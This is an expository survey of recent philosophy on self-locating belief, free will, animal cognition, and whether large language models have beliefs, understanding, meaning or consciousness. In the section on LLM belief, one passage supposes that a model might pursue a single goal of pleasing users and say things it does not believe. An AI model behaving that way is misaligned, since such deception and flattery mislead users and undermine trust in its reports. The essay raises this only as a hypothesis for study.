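In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) answers that he never claimed that people need an inner "I" or "now". He had borrowed the phrase "essential indexical" from Castañeda, who used it for words that no other words can define, but he meant something else by it. In his example, Jane tells her office-mate Fred that a meeting starts at noon, then looks at her watch, says that it starts now, and runs. Fred can understand why she is leaving from her use of "now", but not from "noon" alone. Perry adds that a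 man who sees a beer in front of him learns something about his own situation, and moves his own arm to reach for it, without any inner word for himself. This position is more modest than the one many readers found in the 1979 paper, and Millikan's objection doesn't apply to it.

### Builes on center indifference

If people can be unsure which center they occupy, they need a way to divide their confidence among the possibilities. Giving every hypothesis equal probability produces conflicting answers, depending on how the hypotheses are divided. The probability that a die lands on one would be 1/2 if the hypotheses are "one" and "not one", but 1/6 if each face is a separate hypothesis. In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes calls for equal credence only among centers within a single world. If a world contains a finite number *n* of centers that fit a person's evidence, her credence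 in being at any one of them, given that world, should be 1/*n*.

Suppose Ana knows that a computer is running nine conscious simulated duplicates of her, all with exactly her present evidence. Given that evidence, she could be the original or any of the nine duplicates, so her credence in being the original should be 1/10.

Builes gives two main reasons for the principle. The hypotheses differ only in which center is Ana's, so neither can be simpler or explain more than the other. Unequal credences would also force people with the same evidence to disagree. Suppose Ana and a duplicate are in indistinguishable rooms, and someone will torture the person in one of them. If Ana is 90 percent sure that she is in the safe room, her duplicate is also 90 percent sure of being in the safe room, so each thinks the other is probably the victim.

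The principle supports two well-known arguments. Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, from 2003, supposes that later generations will run huge numbers of conscious simulations of people like their ancestors. Most minds like ours would then be simulated, and Bostrom infers that we would probably be among them, which requires some principle of indifference. The other argument concerns Boltzmann brains, which are observers that form when particles come together in the right way by chance. This is extremely unlikely, but a universe that lasts much longer than 10^(10^66) years could contain so many of these brains that they vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Some would briefly have exactly Ana's experiences. The physicist Sean Carroll says that the leading cosmological model arguably describes such a universe, and he would reject any theory on which nearly all observers are Boltzmann brains.

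### What counts as one world

Whether Ana shares a world with duplicates who live much later depends partly on the nature of time. Eternalists hold that past, present and future things all exist, and presentists that only present things do. There is a similar question about other universes. Lewis's modal realism holds that every possible universe exists and is as real as ours. Builes distinguishes four versions of the principle:

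| Version | Equal credence over people with one's evidence who... | Builes's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 3-D | exist at one time in one universe | Arbitrary, and relativity gives distant people no single "same time" |
| 4-D | live at any time in one universe | Arbitrary if other universes are real, and unclear if the future is open |
| 5-D | could possibly exist | Treats a chaotic world as no less likely than an orderly one |
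| Builes's own | exist anywhere in reality | |

On his preferred reading, what Ana should believe about herself depends on what she thinks exists. If the nine simulations are running now, her credence in being the original should be 1/10 whatever her view of time. If they will run a thousand years from now, her credence should still be 1/10 if she is an eternalist, but the principle doesn't constrain it if she is a presentist.

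Builes thinks this could even provide evidence about time. Suppose one person exists on Monday in a room labeled "1", and two exist on Tuesday in rooms labeled "1" and "2". All three have the same evidence and can't see the labels. An eternalist should have credence 1/3 in being in room "2". A presentist who thinks Monday and Tuesday are equally likely should have credence 1/4. If Ana is undecided between the two views and finds a "2" on her door, her credence in eternalism rises from 1/2 to 4/7. But the principle doesn't require presentists to treat the days as equally likely. If her credence in Monday, given presentism, were below 1/3, finding the "2" would support presentism instead.

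One argument holds that eternalism leads to doubt about the external world. Suppose Ana's evidence consists only of her experiences, and that over the whole of history countless Boltzmann brains have the same experiences. If eternalism is true, all these brains exist and belong to her world. She should therefore divide her credence about who she is equally among them and herself, and conclude that she is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. A presentist can treat future brains like merely possible ones, and has a problem only if many such brains exist now.

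Some philosophers hold that Ana's evidence includes the fact that she has hands, and a bare brain has none. Builes replies that chance could also produce whole planets with people on them. He admits that if history contains infinitely many observers of both kinds, the argument needs a further principle about proportions.

The argument from modal realism to doubt about induction is more technical. Let H be the complete history of Ana's universe up to now, and let L be a deterministic law, which allows only one future after H. Exactly one universe contains both H and L. But according to modal realism, many universes share H and then diverge. For every positive number *r*, one of them ends *r* seconds from now. That makes uncountably many universes, each with someone who has Ana's evidence. She has to give each universe the same credence, which must be zero because any positive credence would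 add up to more than 1 across enough universes. Her credence in L is therefore zero, even if L has passed every test for trillions of years.

Builes takes this as a reason to reject modal realism. However, the argument applies the indifference principle to infinitely many people. When he defends the principle against puzzles about infinity, he says one can fall back on a version limited to finite cases. That version does not apply here, so a modal realist who accepts only that version can go on trusting induction.

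### Bias instead of indifference

In their 2026 draft *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues consider giving up indifference altogether. Many replies to skepticism give a person reason to trust her own experience but no reason to think that others aren't deceived. For example, one reply says that she could not inquire into anything without such trust. Under center indifference, she can't be confident that she is an ordinary observer unless she doubts that the world contains many deceived duplicates of her. If engineers were close to putting brains in vats and feeding them false experiences, she would have to expect them to fail to stay confident.

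The alternative is to give deceived centers less credence by multiplying their share by a discount factor below 1. Suppose Ana's nine simulated duplicates count as deceived and the factor is 0.1. Her credence in being the original is then 1/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 53 percent. With a million duplicates, it falls to about 1 in 100,000, so the discount has to be enormous to make it unlikely that one is a Boltzmann brain.

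Bias can also make a person's credence differ from a known chance. Suppose one person lives on Monday, in a green room, and dies that night. A fair coin is then tossed. On heads, a new person wakes on Tuesday in a white room that green light makes look green. On tails, the new person's room really is green. Heads and tails start out equally likely, and each outcome's probability is divided among the people who would exist. If the deceived person's share is weighted by a factor of 0.1, the Monday person gets 10/11 of the probability of heads but only half of the probability of tails. If she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should therefore be 20/31, or about 65 percent, even though the coin is fair and hasn't been tossed yet.

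One can avoid this by reserving some probability for the possibility that she doesn't exist, and more when the coin lands heads. But another problem remains. Ana has her eyes closed and is certain that the wall in front of her will look red. She has a credence of 1 percent that it is a white wall under trick lighting. When she opens her eyes, the wall looks red, and the discount reduces that credence to about 0.1 percent. She could therefore reassure herself about the lighting just by looking, even though she sees exactly what she expected.

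Discounting whole lives instead of moments solves this problem but brings back the trouble with chance. It is also hard to say who counts as deceived. If being deceived means having rational beliefs that are badly wrong, the definition is circular, because the bias is supposed to help settle which beliefs are rational. Dogramaci and colleagues have no definition they are ready to defend, and they don't choose between bias and indifference.

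### Adlam's case against any required credence

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that rationality doesn't require any particular credence about which of several duplicates one is. When Ana wakes up without a clock, she may not know what time it is, but a physical process determined how long she slept, and she can base her credences on what she knows about that process. If she is one of ten duplicates, however, no process put her into one body rather than another, so once the physical facts about all ten are fixed, there is nothing left for her credence to track.

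Builes thinks that the lack of any reason to favor one center supports giving them equal credence. Adlam replies that we could have a reason to favor one side of a die, since it might be weighted and we can check, but we could never have a reason to favor one duplicate. Adlam adds that dividing credence equally per person is only one way to divide it, and that disagreement between duplicates with unequal credences matters only if there is a single correct answer for one of them to miss.

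Adlam holds that such credences express what a person cares about. Suppose scientists make five copies of Ana and randomly assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. They keep the copies in comas for a year and feed each in proportion to her number. When the copies wake, each must bet on her own number, and because they have identical experiences, they all make the same bet. If they want to maximize their total winnings, they should bet on 1. If they value winnings in proportion to body mass, and the copy with the 10 is more than twice as heavy as either copy with a 1, they should bet on 10. They act as if their credences were equal in the first case and proportional to mass in the second. Similarly, Ana can reasonably bet that she isn't a Boltzmann brain, because a Boltzmann brain wouldn't last long enough to enjoy the winnings.

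If this is right, the simulation argument shows at most that Ana is permitted to believe she is simulated, not that she should. The view has unwelcome consequences in Builes's torture case. According to Adlam, Ana makes no mistake if, for no reason at all, she is 99.9 percent sure that she is in the safe room. And if she cares only about what happens to herself and not her duplicate, the theory gives her no way to decide how much to pay for protection.

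## Agency, understanding and machine minds

Builes stipulates that the simulated duplicates in his arguments are conscious, but stipulation can't settle whether an actual machine has a mind, acts freely or understands anything. The answer depends partly on what minds, free action and understanding are in people and animals, which several *Noûs* papers examine.

### Open options in a deterministic world

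In Elga's cases, deterministic laws and the state of the world in 1900 determine whether Ana will raise her hand. Christian List argues in "Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise" (*Noûs*, 2014) that she may still be able to raise it or not. He agrees that free will requires the ability to do otherwise, but thinks this ability is a matter of psychology and that determinism in physics does not rule it out.

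As a toy example, suppose that every complete physical state of Ana and her surroundings is a number from 10 to 39, and that only the first digit makes a psychological difference. In states 10 to 19 she is wondering whether to raise her hand, in states 20 to 29 she raises it, and in states 30 to 39 she keeps it down. The only law of nature takes states 10–14 to 20–24 and states 15–19 to 30–34. Physics is then deterministic. State 17, for example, can only lead to state 32. But a psychological description includes only the fact that she is wondering, and given that fact and the law, she could either raise her hand or keep it down. In List's terms, both acts are agentially possible. His own model uses whole histories, but it relies on the same idea, that many different physical states can realize one psychological state.

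The obvious objection is that Ana is in state 17, and nobody in state 17 raises her hand. Someone in state 12 would, but that seems irrelevant to what Ana can do. A spinning coin is also "open" in this sense if we ignore the details of its motion, so the openness may only reflect what the description leaves out.

List can answer the point about the coin, because he also requires a free agent to have intentions and to control what she does. He answers the rest by arguing that psychology is more than an imprecise version of physics. The best explanations of what people do mention beliefs, goals and options, and nobody knows how to replace them with explanations about particles, so he concludes that we should take those options as seriously as anything else our best theories require. Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu replied in *Disputatio* in 2017 that this doesn't end the old deadlock over free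 will. Someone who thinks freedom requires that different futures be possible after exactly the same past, down to the last particle, will say that List has changed what counts as the same past.

Other philosophers think that an act can be free even if no alternative was open. In "Indirect compatibilism" (2024; abstract on PhilArchive), for example, Andrew Latham counts an act as free if the right sort of conscious process caused it, or if an unconscious process caused it under the right sort of conscious influence. The second condition allows things people do without thinking to be free.

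List extended his view to machines in "Can AI Systems Have Free Will?" (*Synthese*, 2025). He argues that the test is whether there are good explanatory reasons to treat a system as an agent that has intentions, chooses between alternatives and controls the resulting actions, not whether its algorithms are random or its behavior is unpredictable. A deterministic program could pass this test. The objection about state 17 is harder to ignore for machines, because engineers can often inspect a program's exact state and run it again.

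### Boyle on stalemates about animal minds

People with the same evidence can disagree about whether a system has intentions. Boyle's "Disagreement and Classification in Comparative Cognitive Science", from the third issue of 2024, is about why questions of the form "Do nonhumans have C?", where C is some human capacity, are so often unproductive.

In 1998, for example, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment in which scrub jays hid worms, which rot, and peanuts, which keep. Jays that had learned that worms rot looked for the worms after four hours, but for the peanuts after five days. They apparently remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Some researchers would call this episodic memory, the kind people have of particular events in their lives. Others would object that people also relive those events, and that nothing in the experiment shows that jays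 do. Both sides accept the results but disagree about which features of human memory a bird would need in order to have episodic memory, so more results of the same kind won't settle the question.

Boyle proposes asking instead whether the two capacities belong to one natural kind, a group whose members have something in common that explains why they are alike in other ways. Gold is a standard example, but jade does not qualify because the name covers two different minerals that happen to look similar. Researchers can look for a shared mechanism, or for similar patterns of error, without first agreeing on a definition of episodic memory, much as chemists could study gold before anyone knew its atomic number.

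The approach may not always give a single answer. Diamond and graphite are the same kind of thing to someone interested in elements, but different kinds to a jeweler. Jay memory and human memory could likewise belong together for some purposes and not for others. Even so, each side would have to say what its classification explains, which a disagreement over the word "memory" doesn't require.

Disputes about AI can stall for similar reasons. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), a survey in *Philosophy Compass*, notes that researchers use words such as "reasoning" and "understanding" in different ways and often leave their assumptions unstated. It also describes David Chalmers's proposal to look in machines for "generalized propositional attitudes", which would resemble beliefs and desires without having every feature of the human ones.

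### Belief in large language models

Most of the current debate is about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections have adjustable weights. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "To be or not to", for example, it should give a high probability to "be". The developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it can hold conversations and carry out tasks.

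Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that an LLM only predicts words because it was trained to predict them, since this confuses the goal of training with a full description of the trained system. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that people only leave descendants because natural selection favored those who did.

To find out what a model does, researchers have to look inside it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a simpler program, called a probe, to work out what was on each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. When the researchers changed the activity to alter what it indicated about a square, the model's next move changed to fit the altered board,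 which showed that the model had information about the board and used it. Later work suggests that the model relies on a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict, so it may not represent the board in a single, consistent way.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from evidence of this kind that LLMs represent the world. They leave open whether LLMs have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. Coding agents, which are LLMs with tools for writing and running programs, break a task into parts, test their work and revise their plans when something fails. It seems natural to explain this behavior in terms of beliefs and goals. The agents' goals come from the user's instructions, but employees also take on many goals from their managers.

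Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability a more serious problem. A small change in the wording of a request can greatly change an LLM's behavior, which makes it hard to attribute one set of goals to it. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that the model might have one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The second suggestion is hard to test by conversation alone, since almost any inconsistency could be explained as a lie.

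Looking for beliefs inside the model is also difficult. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. Probes trained on one set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had probably learned to detect some other feature that true statements in the training set happened to share.

Web searches found no *Noûs* papers from 2025 or 2026 on LLMs or on consciousness in AI, though some may exist. An older *Noûs* paper, Grace Helton's "If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It", which first appeared online in 2018, bears on whether LLMs have beliefs. Helton argues that a state someone is unable to revise isn't a belief, because a person believes something only if she is obligated to give it up when she gets strong evidence against it, and she can be obligated to do only what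 she is able to do.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider how a skeptic could use this argument against LLMs. Training changes a model's weights, but they usually stay fixed once people start using it. If the model can no longer learn, it has no beliefs by Helton's standard. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that LLMs do learn within a conversation. If a user gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then the name Marie Curie, the model can pick up the pattern and give Curie's nationality. In one study, GPT-2 improved with more examples roughly in line with probability theory. The model doesn't retain what it learns for the next conversation, but people also forget things they have learned.

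This reply protects only some of an LLM's possible beliefs. Philosophers distinguish occurrent beliefs, active at the moment, from dispositional beliefs, which a person has even while asleep. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that an LLM could have the first kind without the second, because its stored information stays the same. The nationalities example also shows a model picking up a pattern, while Helton's argument is about giving up a belief when evidence contradicts it. A better test would be to give a model strong evidence against one of its earlier answers and see whether it also revises related answers.

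### Understanding a proof

Someone can believe every step of a mathematical proof and still not understand it. In "Understanding in Mathematics", from the fourth issue of 2024, Hamami and Morris argue that such a person lacks a rational reconstruction of the proof's plan. Their notion of a plan draws partly on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who studies how people carry out large plans by forming smaller ones.

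Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is short enough to serve as an example. If we multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, some prime must divide the result, because every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the prime that divides it is not on the list. Therefore no finite list contains all the primes.

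A student could check each of these sentences and still wonder why anyone would multiply the primes and add 1. To answer that, she has to reconstruct the plan, which is to find a prime missing from the list. It is enough to find a number above 1 that no prime on the list divides, since any prime that divides it must be missing. Multiplying the primes and adding 1 is an easy way to get such a number.

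If the list is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, multiplying the primes and adding 1 gives 30,031, which equals 59 × 509 and so isn't prime. A student who thinks the plan was to construct a new prime will conclude that something has gone wrong. One who has understood the proof will see that 59 and 509 are both primes missing from the list. She can also tell that subtracting 1 would have worked as well, and that adding 2 would not, because 30,032 is even.

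Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, which later appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, start from the broader idea that understanding is a matter of seeing connections. They distinguish three kinds in LLMs:

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions or images of one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge |
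| State-of-the-world | Separate concepts, in a fact | Michael Jordan is a basketball player |
| Principled | Many facts, by a general rule | Addition on a clock face |

The bridge example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an LLM made by Anthropic. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and most strongly when the bridge was the topic. When they forced this activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the pattern affects what the model writes.

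Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small model on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. At first it memorized the examples and did badly on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general method that worked on new sums, and the memorized answers then disappeared from the network. This change is hard to explain if these systems only store and repeat text. But Beckmann and Queloz add that general methods exist alongside crude shortcuts in the same LLM, so a good answer to one question is limited evidence about how the model will answer the next.

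The model that learned clock arithmetic resembles a student who has mastered a method, but Hamami and Morris require more than that for understanding a proof. The step-by-step reasoning that many LLMs now write out before answering may not reveal the plan. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of this reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and that training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning can even improve a model's performance. A better test than reading the model's explanation would be to change a proof, as in the example of adding 2, and ask what still works.

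### Meaning and consciousness

Some philosophers deny that an LLM's explanations mean anything. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, a chapter for an Oxford University Press volume, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if they are used with the right intentions, and that LLMs can't plausibly have such intentions.

One reply to this argument starts from how names work. Saul Kripke argued that a person who knows almost nothing about Einstein can still refer to him by name, because a chain of earlier uses leads back to Einstein. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that an LLM's words could refer in the same way, if the model counts as part of the linguistic community. But Kripke also thought that each speaker must intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, which brings back the problem of intentions. Jessica Pepp denies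 that this intention is necessary and compares LLMs to children, who can pass on a name just by repeating it. Repetition doesn't obviously explain what happens when an LLM makes up a new name, for example for part of a picture it has drawn out of keyboard characters, because there is no earlier use to inherit. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who call this the novel reference problem, suggest that LLMs may have the necessary intentions if attributing such intentions to them best explains their behavior.

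Consciousness raises separate issues, because a system might have beliefs in some useful sense without having any experiences. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) recommends more caution in attributing consciousness to LLMs than in attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires. In one survey, however, 67 percent of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more.

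According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers and cognitive scientists increasingly agree that current LLMs are unlikely to be conscious. Some think consciousness depends on metabolism and other features of living bodies. If they are right, no computer could run the conscious duplicates in Builes's examples. Others think the right program would be conscious, but that LLMs lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states. Engineers could add those features, so this reason might not apply to later systems.

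### When a prediction is unjust

In "On the Site of Predictive Justice", from the third issue of 2024, Lazar and Stone discuss the possibility that a machine's predictions are open to moral criticism even if the machine has no mind. People usually criticize machine-learning models for the harm that follows when someone acts on their predictions, for example by refusing a loan. Lazar and Stone argue that a model can also be morally criticized for performing worse for systematically disadvantaged groups, whatever happens afterwards.

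Suppose a model predicts from medical records who will develop an eye disease. It misses 5 percent of cases among most patients but 20 percent among members of a poor minority, because its developers had few records from them. No doctor ever uses it. If only harm matters, there is nothing to object to, but on Lazar and Stone's view the difference in accuracy can itself be grounds for criticism. Their principle concerns disadvantaged groups, so it would not cover a model that was less accurate for people born on Tuesdays, though that model would still be flawed.

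A critic could answer that the unused model seems unjust only because it would do harm if somebody used it, or because its developers were careless. Lazar and Stone relate their view to doxastic wrongs, which consist in what someone believes about a person. If a guest at a club assumes a Black member is a waiter, the member may have a complaint even if the guest never says anything. The comparison with the eye-disease model is imperfect because the guest has a belief and the model may have none. Lazar and Stone's principle avoids this difficulty by judging the model on its performance, but a defender still has to explain why a patient is wronged by a prediction that nobody believes.
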